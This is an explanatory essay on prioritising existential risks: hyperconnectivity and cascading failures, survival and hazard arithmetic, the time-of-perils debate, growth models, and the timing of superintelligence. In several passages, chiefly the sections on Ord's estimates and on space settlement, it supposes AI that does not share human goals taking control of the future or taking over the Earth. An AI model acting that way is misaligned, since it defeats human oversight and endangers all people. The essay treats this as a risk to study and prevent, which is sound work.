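# Near-Term and Long-Term Existential Risk: Setting Priorities, and How Much Attention Hyperconnected Technology Deserves

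## What "near-term" and "long-term" mean, and the claim about connected technology

An existential risk is the chance of an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. A nuclear war whose fallout left no survivors would be such an event. A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious harm worldwide but from which humanity may still recover, such as a pandemic that kills one person in ten and then ends. The two differ more in permanence than in the number of deaths. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, describes a novel by Olaf Stapledon in which the world's population falls to 35 people and a new human species descends from them. The story continues for two billion years, but the 35 survivors could not have known whether humanity would recover.

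People who work to prevent existential catastrophe disagree about whether to focus on the coming decade, the century, or longer. They usually frame the disagreement as "near-term" versus "long-term" risk, and those labels cause much of the trouble.

### Three dates

A horizon is the period of future time a plan covers. In this debate, it can refer to when the danger occurs, when the work takes effect, or when the benefits arrive.

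Suppose a group sets out to stop a pandemic that would otherwise break out in 2032. The danger is near, and the work has to take effect by then. The benefits also begin in 2032, but if the pandemic would have killed everyone, they continue for as long as there are people. A critic who calls this near-term work is referring to the outbreak, and a supporter who calls it long-term work is referring to the descendants, so both are right and they do not disagree.

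Founding a research field is slow because the founders spend years training students and settling on methods before anyone produces a result that a government could use. The danger the field addresses may be near or distant. The Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss the dangers of nuclear arms, began in 1957, when thermonuclear weapons already existed, and the Nobel committee honoured them 38 years later. Quick work can also address a distant danger. For example, diplomats might sign a treaty this year on a technology that nobody will build for decades.

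The phrase "far future" has misled people in this way, as Kristoffersson (2020) complained in *The 'far future' is not just the far future* to fellow members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. He wrote that most people working on existential risk expected a great technological transformation within 50 years. The median person alive was under 30 and world life expectancy was about 72, so the average living person could expect to see most of that period. He proposed keeping "far future" for work that would affect almost nothing within 50 years. His evidence about the field's expectations was thin, consisting mainly of a 2017 survey in which the median AI expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061, and his own impression that his colleagues thought much the same. His point about the label holds even if the 50-year estimate was wrong.

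One reader answered that "long-term" need not exclude the short term, since people use it because most of the benefit supposedly lies far ahead. That is a fair description of the usage, and it shows that the reader was referring to when the benefits would come, while Kristoffersson was referring to when the danger would strike. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Kristoffersson quotes, gives an extreme case for distant benefits. He estimates that each century of delay in colonising our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes about 10^38 human lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Yet Bostrom also argued that avoiding extinction matters greatly even to someone who counts only people already alive. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, is also a claim about when the benefits come, and it leaves open when the danger strikes.

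### From millions of years to a few

Until the 19th century, hardly anyone thought that natural causes could end the human species. Beard and Torres give several reasons. Religious accounts of the end of the world dominated the subject, and most scientists doubted that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to extinct mammoths and mastodons. Before Darwin, most also believed that humans stood apart from nature. When the idea of human extinction took hold, writers often placed it very far in the future. The second law of thermodynamics implied that the sun would run down, and in 1895 H. G. Wells sent his time traveller 30 million years ahead to a cold and nearly lifeless Earth.

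Nuclear weapons made the danger immediate. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and two years later the *Bulletin* introduced its Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global destruction. The clock started at seven minutes to midnight, moved to two minutes in 1953 after the first thermonuclear tests, went back to seventeen minutes in 1991 and reached 100 seconds in 2020. Its setting represents a judgement of how precarious the situation is and doesn't predict a date, but minutes and seconds suit a danger that could arrive at any time.

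Thinking in centuries came with the academic study of existential risk, which took shape in the early 2000s. Beard and Torres trace the field's beginnings to transhumanists, who hoped that technology would transform the human condition and therefore saw a vast future to lose. After 2009, the growth of effective altruism brought in money, recruits and longtermist ethics. More recently, researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy have turned attention to how global systems fail, with less interest in ethics. A century is a convenient unit for anyone weighing the whole future of the species, and Toby Ord's well-known estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe covers the next hundred years.

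Many members of the field now talk about timescales of years, mainly because of AI. In 2020 Kristoffersson quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance that human labour would be obsolete within 20 years at around 35%. AI systems have improved quickly since then, and many in the field now expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation on the scale of an industrial revolution, sooner than they did before. They could change their minds about when the danger strikes without changing their minds about whose lives count, so a longtermist and a parent worried only about their own children can now focus on risks in the same decade.

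### Hyperconnectivity

A separate argument for focusing on the coming decade starts from hyperconnectivity, a condition in which fast networks link most people, devices and software agents, and essential services depend on those networks. The dependence matters as much as the links, because a network for sharing photographs could connect a billion people and still fail without interrupting anyone's water supply.

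The word entered official use through the World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly Davos meeting of business and political leaders. The Forum's *The Global Information Technology Report 2012* described an environment in which people and businesses communicate instantly and machines are just as interconnected, thanks to the growth of mobile devices, big data and social media. The report was largely hopeful and described new opportunities for productivity and well-being.

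The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2012* (2012) covered the dangers of connected technology under the heading "The Dark Side of Connectivity". The report drew on a survey in which 469 experts and industry leaders rated the likelihood and impact of 50 risks over ten years, on a scale of one to five. The Forum's staff reasoned that, with over five billion mobile phones in use and more and more services online, skilled individuals could do damage that had once required the resources of a state. They described how growing capabilities for cyber attack could allow new actors to disrupt commerce, which could in turn weaken global governance. The Oxford Martin School (2012), some of whose academics took part in the survey, described the report's top theme as the failure of global governance to cope with a hyperconnected world.

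Respondents thought it fairly unlikely that a single vulnerability would set off cascading failures of critical infrastructure, but expected a high impact if it did. The World Economic Forum acknowledged that these ratings had little support, since expert opinion was mixed, empirical evidence was scarce, and companies that sell internet security had paid for much of the research. Technology was the only one of five categories in which specialists gave lower ratings than everyone else. They may have understood the systems better or been too used to them, but a survey of this kind can't show which.

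A year later, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2013* shifted the focus from attacks on infrastructure to the spread of falsehood. It describes "digital wildfires", false or provocative messages that spread rapidly through social media and do harm before anyone can correct them. The danger is greatest when tension is already high, or when a message circulates among like-minded people who resist correction. In 2012, for instance, 30,000 people fled Bangalore after text messages warned of revenge attacks on migrants from Assam. But the same networks can also spread corrections. During Hurricane Sandy, a Twitter user claimed that three feet of water covered the trading floor of the New York Stock Exchange, and CNN repeated it. A correction appeared within the hour, and at its peak users shared it more than they had shared the false report.

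### Veitas and Weinbaum's account

*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) offers a fuller theory, drawing on the World Economic Forum's *Perspectives on a Hyperconnected World* (2013) and a 2013 *Nature* article by Dirk Helbing about globally networked risks. It defines an agent as anything with some degree of autonomy, intentionality and identity, such as a person, a self-driving car, a company or a city. In a hyperconnected world, every agent has many kinds of links to many other agents, and distances in space and time collapse, so a local disturbance can quickly become global. For example, a disease spreads through air travel, a computer virus crosses the Internet, or a careless rumour starts a run on a financial market.

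Connection is only one of the amplifiers in their account. Another is reflexivity, in which people's beliefs about a system change the system. For example, a share price dips at random, nervous traders sell because they expect a further fall, and their selling causes it. Change also accelerates, because people respond to information by creating events, which generate more information, until events happen faster than anyone can make sense of them. Engineers and managers build for efficiency, so each part needs all the others and the loss of one may stop the whole system. Finally, societies tend to respond to shocks by restricting what their members may do. Veitas and Weinbaum compare this to a patient who guards an injured limb long after it has healed and ends up stiffer and easier to hurt.

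They want society to stay connected, but with many different ways of doing each thing and with modules that can fail separately. Living things, they point out, fail and recover all the time because their parts compensate for one another. For example, they say, a human brain loses thousands of neurons a day with little effect, while a single faulty bit can bring down a large computer. If they are right, the world's fragility depends more on the way its parts are connected than on how many connections there are. However, they rely entirely on analogy and example, and do not estimate how much a given rise in connectivity changes the chance of a collapse.

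### The claim in five premises

A few more terms are needed to state the claim exactly. A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failed part causes others to fail. A connected disruption is a severe, wide failure of services or institutions that spreads in this way through the networks that link people, devices and software agents. The claim that connected technology deserves more attention from people who work on existential risk then comes to this:

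1. Connection among people, devices and software agents is growing fast.
2. Connection spreads failure.
3. The resulting failure could be large enough to matter existentially.
4. It could come within about a decade.
5. The danger gets too little attention.

No author discussed here argues for all five, so the claim combines points that different people made for different purposes.

The claims that connection is growing and that it spreads failure have the widest support. Both appear in the Forum's 2012 and 2013 reports and in the work of Veitas and Weinbaum. The second claim needs qualifying, because the Sandy case shows that connection also spreads things other than failure.

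Far fewer sources claim that connected technology is an existential risk. Veitas and Weinbaum do, calling the mechanisms that amplify fragility an existential risk to humanity. One of their three possible futures is systemic collapse through a cascade of economic meltdown, escalating local conflicts and failing governments. But most of what they describe fits the definition of a global catastrophe, because they never argue that the survivors could not rebuild. They also say that a person of modest means can now build a nuclear device or a lethal biological agent. Even if that is so, the cause is the spread of knowledge, and no network has to fail for it to happen. David Manheim also raises the possibility of existential risk with his later "fragile world hypothesis", on which growing complexity may itself make civilisation dangerously fragile. The World Economic Forum's 2012 report instead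 covered combinations of risks to prosperity and security "rather than focusing on a single existential risk".

A weaker reading of "matter existentially" is easier to defend. A connected disruption might be a risk factor, meaning that it makes an existential catastrophe more likely without itself ending humanity's prospects. For example, it might push two nuclear powers towards war.

The World Economic Forum's survey was designed to ask about ten-year periods, which ended in 2022 and 2023, and its respondents rated a cascading infrastructure failure as fairly unlikely within them. Veitas and Weinbaum expect fragility to increase in the "near future" but name no decade. The Forum also compared warnings about the Internet's dangers to early claims about its transforming power, which looked wildly exaggerated when the dot-com bubble burst but merely premature a decade later. The warnings might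 likewise be right about the danger but wrong about the date. That should worry anyone who relies on this premise, because much of the argument depends on the date.

The claim that connected technology is neglected has the least support. Lee Howell, who edited the 2013 report, wrote in its foreword that companies often play down or ignore global risks in their own risk management, but he meant all 50 risks and was not comparing networks with pandemics or AI. The Forum's experts did not overlook the subject either, since they ranked cyber attacks fourth of the 50 for likelihood in 2012. Veitas and Weinbaum come closest to a claim about priorities. They write that the present approach to the Singularity (the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and then improves far beyond it) is more important than speculation about the Singularity itself, but they did not ask how many people were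 working on either.

### What "deserves more attention" requires

Whether a danger deserves more attention depends on how likely it is, how large the loss would be, how few people already work on it, and whether effort helps. These tests help decide where the next researcher or grant should go. A danger can deserve more attention than it gets today and still deserve less than AI or engineered disease.

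The tests combine roughly as a product. If *p* is the chance of the disaster within the horizon, *s* the loss if it happens, and *r* the fraction of the risk that one more unit of effort removes, then that unit is worth about *p* × *s* × *r*. In an invented example, one disaster has a 20% chance of killing a million people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion. The expected deaths are 200,000 and eight million, so the unlikely disaster looks forty times as important. But if a unit of effort removes 5% of the likelier risk and only 0.1% of the other, the order reverses, because the unit saves 10,000 lives in expectation if it goes to the likelier disaster and 8,000 if it goes to the larger one.

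Neglect affects this calculation through *r*. When few people work on a danger, the cheap and obvious measures are probably still undone, so a newcomer achieves more. This inference can fail, because people sometimes leave a problem alone after finding that nothing works.

Of these tests, the five premises cover likelihood, scale and neglect, but not whether effort helps. As remedies, Veitas and Weinbaum want diversity and modularity, and the World Economic Forum hoped in 2013 for more sceptical users of social media and for software that flags disputed information. Neither offers evidence that such measures would lower the chance of a worldwide cascade. Without that evidence, someone could accept all five premises and still have no reason to move any researchers to this problem.

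## How risk adds up over time, and what reducing it now is worth

Existential risk recurs, so humanity has to survive this decade and then the next. Multiplying likelihood, loss and the effect of effort doesn't account for this, because it treats a disaster as one event with one probability. The case for reducing risk in a given decade depends on how much of the danger falls in that decade and how much future lies beyond it.

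### The survival formula

The hazard rate is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened before. To survive several periods, humanity has to survive every one of them, so the chances of survival multiply:

*S* = (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ)

Here *S* is the chance of surviving all *n* periods, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the hazard rates. A hazard of 1% a month leaves an 88.6% chance of surviving the year, so the year's risk is 11.4%. Simple addition gives 12%, which is slightly too high because a catastrophe in March rules out another in April. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models AI development, uses a continuous version of the formula. The hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For a hazard of 1% a month, *H* is 0.12 after a year, which again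 gives a risk of about 11%.

Over a long enough time, even a small constant risk of extinction becomes a near certainty. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and at a risk of 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long is about two in a billion. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that the risk from natural causes must be much lower, and estimates it at about 1 in 10,000 per century. This argument can't cover human-made dangers, because the oldest of those that worry him most are less than a century old.

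### What one in six leaves open

Ord's one-in-six estimate for the century combines all causes, as he explained in episode *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) of the podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The largest part is a 1 in 10 risk from AI that does not share human goals. To get this figure, he multiplies a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they lose control of the future if they do. Engineered pandemics add 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change add 1 in 1,000 each. Most of the rest allows for unforeseen dangers.

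These are subjective, order-of-magnitude figures, and Ord does not think his evidence compels anyone to share them. He dates a catastrophe to the point when nobody can prevent it any longer, which may come well before anyone dies. He also assumes that people will respond to the danger, and puts the total risk at about one in three if they mostly keep ignoring it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, written almost four years after the book, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen.

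A one-in-six risk over the century can be spread across its decades in different ways. If the risk is the same in all ten, their survival chances must multiply to five in six, so each decade carries about 1.8%, and the coming one accounts for roughly a ninth of the century's risk. If the coming decade instead carries 10%, the survival chances of the other nine must multiply to 0.833 ÷ 0.9, or 0.926, which leaves about 0.85% for each. The coming decade then accounts for 60% of the century's risk.

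Two people could therefore agree that the risk is one in six and still disagree about what to do. The first has little reason to favour this decade's dangers over those of the 2060s, though work on the later dangers might have to begin now if it is slow. The second should assign most researchers to dangers that could strike within ten years. To settle the disagreement, they need estimates of when the dangerous technologies will arrive, which the one-in-six figure doesn't provide.

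### What a reduction is worth if the risk never changes

Knowing where the danger lies doesn't tell us how much reducing it is worth. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. It assumes that every century carries the same risk *r*, every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, all catastrophes are extinctions, and an action today affects only this century's risk.

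1. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*. The whole future is worth *v* times the sum of these chances, which comes to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.
2. If humanity gets through this century, it has gained *v* and faces the same prospect again. Survival is therefore worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*.
3. An action that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk lowers the risk from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. The chance of survival rises by *fr*.
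4. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk *r* cancels out, so the value of a 1% cut doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When risk is high, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is expected to be shorter, because the same high risk returns in the next century. If the risk is one in six per century, the cut adds 1 in 600 to the chance of survival, and survival is worth six centuries. If the risk is 1 in 600, the cut adds 1 in 60,000, and survival is worth 600 centuries. Multiplying the added chance by the value of survival gives a hundredth of a century in both cases.

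A hundredth of a century of human life is still a great deal. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today, but he disputes that such work has astronomical value. In this model, removing a trillionth of the century's risk is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

Perhaps it's unfair to compare equal fractions, since halving a 20% risk may be much harder than halving a 2% one. Thorstad also considers cuts of a fixed size. Removing one percentage point gains 0.01*v*/*r*, so the cut is worth less in a more dangerous world: a twentieth of a century's value when the risk is 20%, but five centuries' value when it is 0.2%. Lasting effects also help less than one might expect. At 20% risk per century, an institution that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century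 would gain only five-ninths of a century's value.

The result is less secure if later centuries are worth more than this one. Suppose the risk is one in six per century and we cut this century's risk by 1%. By Thorstad's formula, the cut is worth 0.06 centuries if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, about 0.7 if it grows with the square, and about 11 if it grows with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in all directions at a constant speed. Thorstad doubts that such fast growth is plausible, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink. The growth would also have to begin soon, because if the risk stays at one in six, humanity probably won't last long enough to benefit from a late start.

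### What changes if the danger passes

If the risk is instead one in six this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one, surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries rather than six. A 1% cut in this century's risk adds 1 in 600 to the chance of reaching that future, so it gains about 17 centuries' worth of value. Under constant risk, the same cut gained 0.01. The gain is more than a thousand times larger because later centuries are safer, while this century's risk is the same in both cases.

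This is the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will become very low if humanity survives this period. Thorstad extends the model to a perilous period of any length. The table uses his formula to show the gain, in centuries' worth of value, from a 1% cut in this century's risk if the risk is one in six in each perilous century.

| Perilous centuries, counting this one | Later risk 1 in 100 | Later risk 1 in 1,000 | Later risk 1 in 10,000 |
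|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

So the danger has to end fairly soon and the risk has to fall very far. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so she should spend heavily on surviving it. The other faces it for a year, so he will almost certainly die whatever he does and would do better to enjoy the time he has.

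The same arithmetic can estimate the value of reducing risk in the coming decade. Suppose risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this century, and we can remove 1% of the next ten years' risk. If this century's risk is spread evenly across its decades, that reduction is worth about 1.5 centuries. If the coming decade alone carries a 10% risk, it is worth about nine. Without a time of perils, and assuming value doesn't grow rapidly, both figures drop to a small fraction of a century. The very large value many people place on near-term work therefore depends on there being a time of perils. How much a benefit thousands of years away should count is a separate question that depends on discounting.

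The hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. Someone who gives it a 10% chance, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the 1% cut at about 1.7 centuries, which is still well over a hundred times the constant-risk figure. But the hypothesis needs some support, and the obvious reason for thinking risk is high now counts against it. Thorstad asks why, if new technology has made this century dangerous, the more powerful technology of later centuries would not make them more dangerous.

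Ord replies that a risk this high can't last. At one in six per century, humanity has only a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, so either people reduce the risk or humanity doesn't survive. This is a good reason to think the dangerous period will be short, but not to expect that it will end well.

### Space, wisdom and wealth

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who coined the phrase "time of perils", thought that every surviving civilisation would have to settle space. A species on many planets could survive the loss of one. Thorstad grants that this would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of one in six. An engineered disease could travel on the settlers' ships, and a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would probably reach Mars too. Settlements many light years away might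 get some warning, but people will not have spread that far for many millennia, and by then the gain in the table has almost vanished.

Sagan also hoped that people would grow wiser. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that the effect may be too small. If the government of a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. For India or China, which each hold more than 15%, the factor would be below seven. Even the larger factor might make existential risk only twenty times as important to a government, and caring twenty times as much wouldn't necessarily cut the risk even twentyfold. Reducing the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 would mean cutting it by a factor of nearly 1,700.

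The record of actual responses is mixed. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. Since then, astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, and they believe they have found all the larger ones. Ord says the chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth in the next century is now at most a hundredth of the long-run average. The hypothesis needs this kind of fall in risk, but this one came from learning that no known large asteroid was on course to hit the Earth, not from deflecting one. It was also a problem that one country could afford to study and that no rival was trying to make worse. Covid is less encouraging. Ord had expected a clear threat to unite people, and found that it did so for a few months before they divided along the usual national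 and political lines. Afterwards, Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

The most developed argument for a time of perils comes from economics. In a model that Aschenbrenner published in 2020, people divide their labour between consumption goods, which raise the hazard rate, and safety goods, which lower it:

hazard = *k* × *C*^ε ÷ *G*^β

*C* is the output of consumption goods, *G* is the output of safety goods, and *k*, ε and β are constants. Because of the exponents, the hazard falls only if safety output grows more than ε/β times as fast as consumption. For example, if ε is twice β, safety output must grow more than twice as fast.

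Aschenbrenner expects this to happen because people's priorities change as they get richer. A second car adds less to life than the first, while a richer society has more to lose in a catastrophe. People therefore move workers and research from consumption into safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that this shift requires only fairly standard assumptions, chiefly that extra consumption matters less as people consume more. Risk rises while people are poor, then peaks and declines. Economists call this path a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern some have proposed for pollution.

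The hazard also has to decline fast enough. If it starts at one in six per century and halves every century, the cumulative hazard never exceeds one third, and by Gan's formula the chance of surviving forever is about 72%. If it instead falls as 1/6, 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 and so on, it still approaches zero, but the sum grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. Aschenbrenner accepts that his model can fail, because it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe if a larger economy adds a great deal of risk and research soon yields less and less.

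Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that most people worried about existential risk blame it on technology and think consumption contributes very little. This objection applies mainly to the 2020 model, since in later versions technology is the source of danger. He adds that safety research can be dangerous too. For example, a country that learns to deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks people should not develop the technique.

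He also doubts whether real governments would make the choices the model assumes. Each country would like the others to pay for global safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's work, one commenter argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) adds that if a powerful AI's values become fixed before anyone notices that growth is raising the risk, the correction may never happen.

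Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, partly address this by stating when their conclusion fails. They argue that faster growth lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, unless policy fails badly enough or speed itself adds enough danger. In the 2025 version, they argue that stopping growth is not safe either once any risky technology exists, and that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero. Rivalry between states is the kind of policy failure that could defeat the argument, and we can't learn from a theoretical model how bad it will be. Timing is also a problem because, on Thorstad's reading, risk in the 2020 model may keep rising for several centuries before it falls. The table shows how much of the gain that removes.

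### AI as the end of the danger

Only one of the usual arguments gives a reason to expect risk to fall both soon and by a large amount. On this argument, a superintelligent AI that shared human goals might detect engineered diseases early, help states avoid war and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Thorstad leaves this argument out of his paper, saying the questions it raises are too hard to settle there. In another paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human intelligence depends on implausible assumptions about growth. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that he also thinks such rapid self-improvement is unlikely, though he would not rule it out.

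McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, says the protection follows from the definition of an aligned superintelligence, which would pose no danger itself and would be able to remove all other dangers. But a definition can't show that anyone will build such a thing, or that it would be strong enough to keep the risk at 1 in 10,000 for thousands of years. The protection would also depend on the technology that Ord considers the largest single danger of the century. People would have to survive the creation of this AI before it could protect them, which raises the question of when to attempt it.

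### What delay does to the total

State risk builds up for as long as a condition lasts. The risk of nuclear war is an example, because each year with large arsenals adds another chance that one starts. People incur transition risk once, when they go through a change such as switching on the first superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the choice of when to make that change to the choice of when to have heart surgery. An untreated patient runs a small risk every day, while the operation carries a large risk on a single day. The patient may find a better surgeon by waiting, but he may also die before then.

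The distinction between state and transition risks helps explain how the same total risk over a century can imply very different risks in a given decade. A constant state risk is spread evenly across the decades, while a transition risk falls in the decade when the transition happens. If dependence on fast networks can lead to an existential catastrophe, that would be a state risk too, lasting as long as the dependence does.

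McAleese compares the risk that a one-year delay in building superintelligence would remove with the risk it would add. He guesses that if someone had built it in 2022, the chance of an existential catastrophe would have been about 50%, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, he adds up the state risks from nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural causes, and gets about 0.003% a year. On those numbers alone, waiting a year removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and humanity could wait a thousand years to build superintelligence.

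The comparison changes when other dangerous technologies are also on the way. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other and unforeseen man-made dangers combine to about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. Superintelligence might help humanity through these other transitions if it comes first and goes well, but not if it comes last. Spread evenly, that 8% adds a little under 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, still well below the one point that McAleese expects research to remove. But his one point is a guess, since nobody has measured the effect, and if the true figure is a tenth of that, the added and removed risk roughly balance.

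Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, turns the trade-off into a rule for when to launch the AI. Let *h* be the yearly background risk and *p* the chance that the launch ends in catastrophe. Humanity's overall chance of survival is the chance of surviving until the launch times 1 − *p*, so waiting helps as long as 1 − *p* grows by a larger percentage each year than *h*. If research cuts *p* by about a tenth every year and *h* is 0.1%, the best time to launch is when *p* has fallen to about 1%. By the same rule, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch when *p* is about 9%. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger if it makes the AI safe enough to tempt a frightened government to launch, but not safe enough for everyone else.

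Slowing AI development reduces transition risk only through what researchers learn in the extra time. Gan's model has one risk for each month that an AI system is in use and another for each step up in capability. If developers take the same steps more slowly, the monthly risk adds up for longer while the risk from the steps stays the same. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. It is 8% under a policy that puts safety research first and then follows the original development path, with spare computing power still going to safety. The 75% is an assumption taken from a forecasting group, and the 8% depends on a further assumption about how productive safety research is.

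Delay can also make the eventual transition worse. McAleese warns that if computers keep getting cheaper while developers wait, many more groups will be able to build a superintelligence when the wait ends, including some with no safety staff. Ord sees a similar danger that many developers will stop just short of the limit, ready to race when it lifts. He still favours a moratorium over a pause, because a pause ends by itself, while a moratorium lasts until people decide they have a good reason to lift it. He suggests that if cheap computing power is the worry, governments could also restrict the few companies that make the equipment for producing advanced chips.

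## Whether the answer depends on counting future generations

If existential risk is about to fall permanently, most of the loss from a catastrophe would be the lives of people who don't exist yet. People who care little about future generations, or who doubt that anyone is worse off for never being born, may still want to prevent a catastrophe in the coming decades because they could die in it.

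### Counting only people now alive

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points averts about 8.2 million deaths in expectation. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. At that price, saving 8.2 million people would cost about $33 billion. A programme that achieved the cut in risk for less would avert more expected deaths per dollar than the nets, even counting only people alive today.

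Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, argued that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree in practice. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, soon enough to kill most readers under 50 if it went badly. Most biosecurity and nuclear projects likewise aim to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years. To separate the two views, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only the living would value each option at 100 million deaths averted, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war.

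Alexander doubted that anyone faces such a choice. By his figures, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which good charities could save for $30 million. He thought $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than that. The practical agreement between short-termists and long-termists depends on this guess, because if the money reduced the risk by less than one in a million, a short-termist should buy bed nets instead.

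In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make the case with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider disasters that kill at least five billion people.

1. Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%) combine to a 17% risk over the century. If the risk is the same in every decade, each carries 1.85%.
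2. Such a disaster would kill at least five people in nine. An American's chance of dying in one within ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. A package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety, would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They expect it to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
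4. The Department of Transportation infers the value of a life from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Its lowest figure, $7 million, makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely. At a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, that cut is worth about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

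Their argument is weakest on the size of the risk reduction, which they ask readers to accept as plausible. On their most cautious figures, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, so it could cost more than it is worth even if the true reduction were more than half their estimate. They have firmer evidence for the pandemic measures. Covid cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

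A private donor might reach a different conclusion. If the whole package averts five million expected deaths worldwide, it costs $80,000 per life, which is cheap for an American agency but twenty times the price of saving a life with bed nets. If the package reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points, it would cost $16,000 per life. The donor could accept Shulman and Thornley's reasoning and still buy nets, unless the best measures in the package are several times more cost-effective than the average.

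### Counting future generations

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. They argue that the best ways to improve that future do many times more good than distributing mosquito nets.

If humanity lasts about a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, and ten billion people live in each century, the future holds 10^14 people. Some estimates rise to 10^36 if people settle the Milky Way, and 10^45 if conscious digital minds do. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10^32 lives to the expected total, so the largest scenarios dominate that total.

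Counting future generations makes a difference even without such numbers. A billion dollars' worth of bed nets saves 250,000 people. If only people alive today count, the same money would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 33,000 to do as much good. If 10^14 future people also count, a cut of 1 in 400 million is enough. The second figure assumes that humanity would then survive for a million years. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity could expect only about six centuries, or 60 billion lives, and the required cut would be about 1 in 240,000.

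The argument also assumes that it is better for more people to live good lives. Greaves and MacAskill first measure value as total well-being, then argue that their conclusion holds under several other views, though they concede that it may depend on how one treats tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this view would have to cut pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in risk, and would soon lose its voters. Public opinion on the premise depends heavily on how the question is framed. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50% among those prompted to think about long-term consequences, and 77% among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

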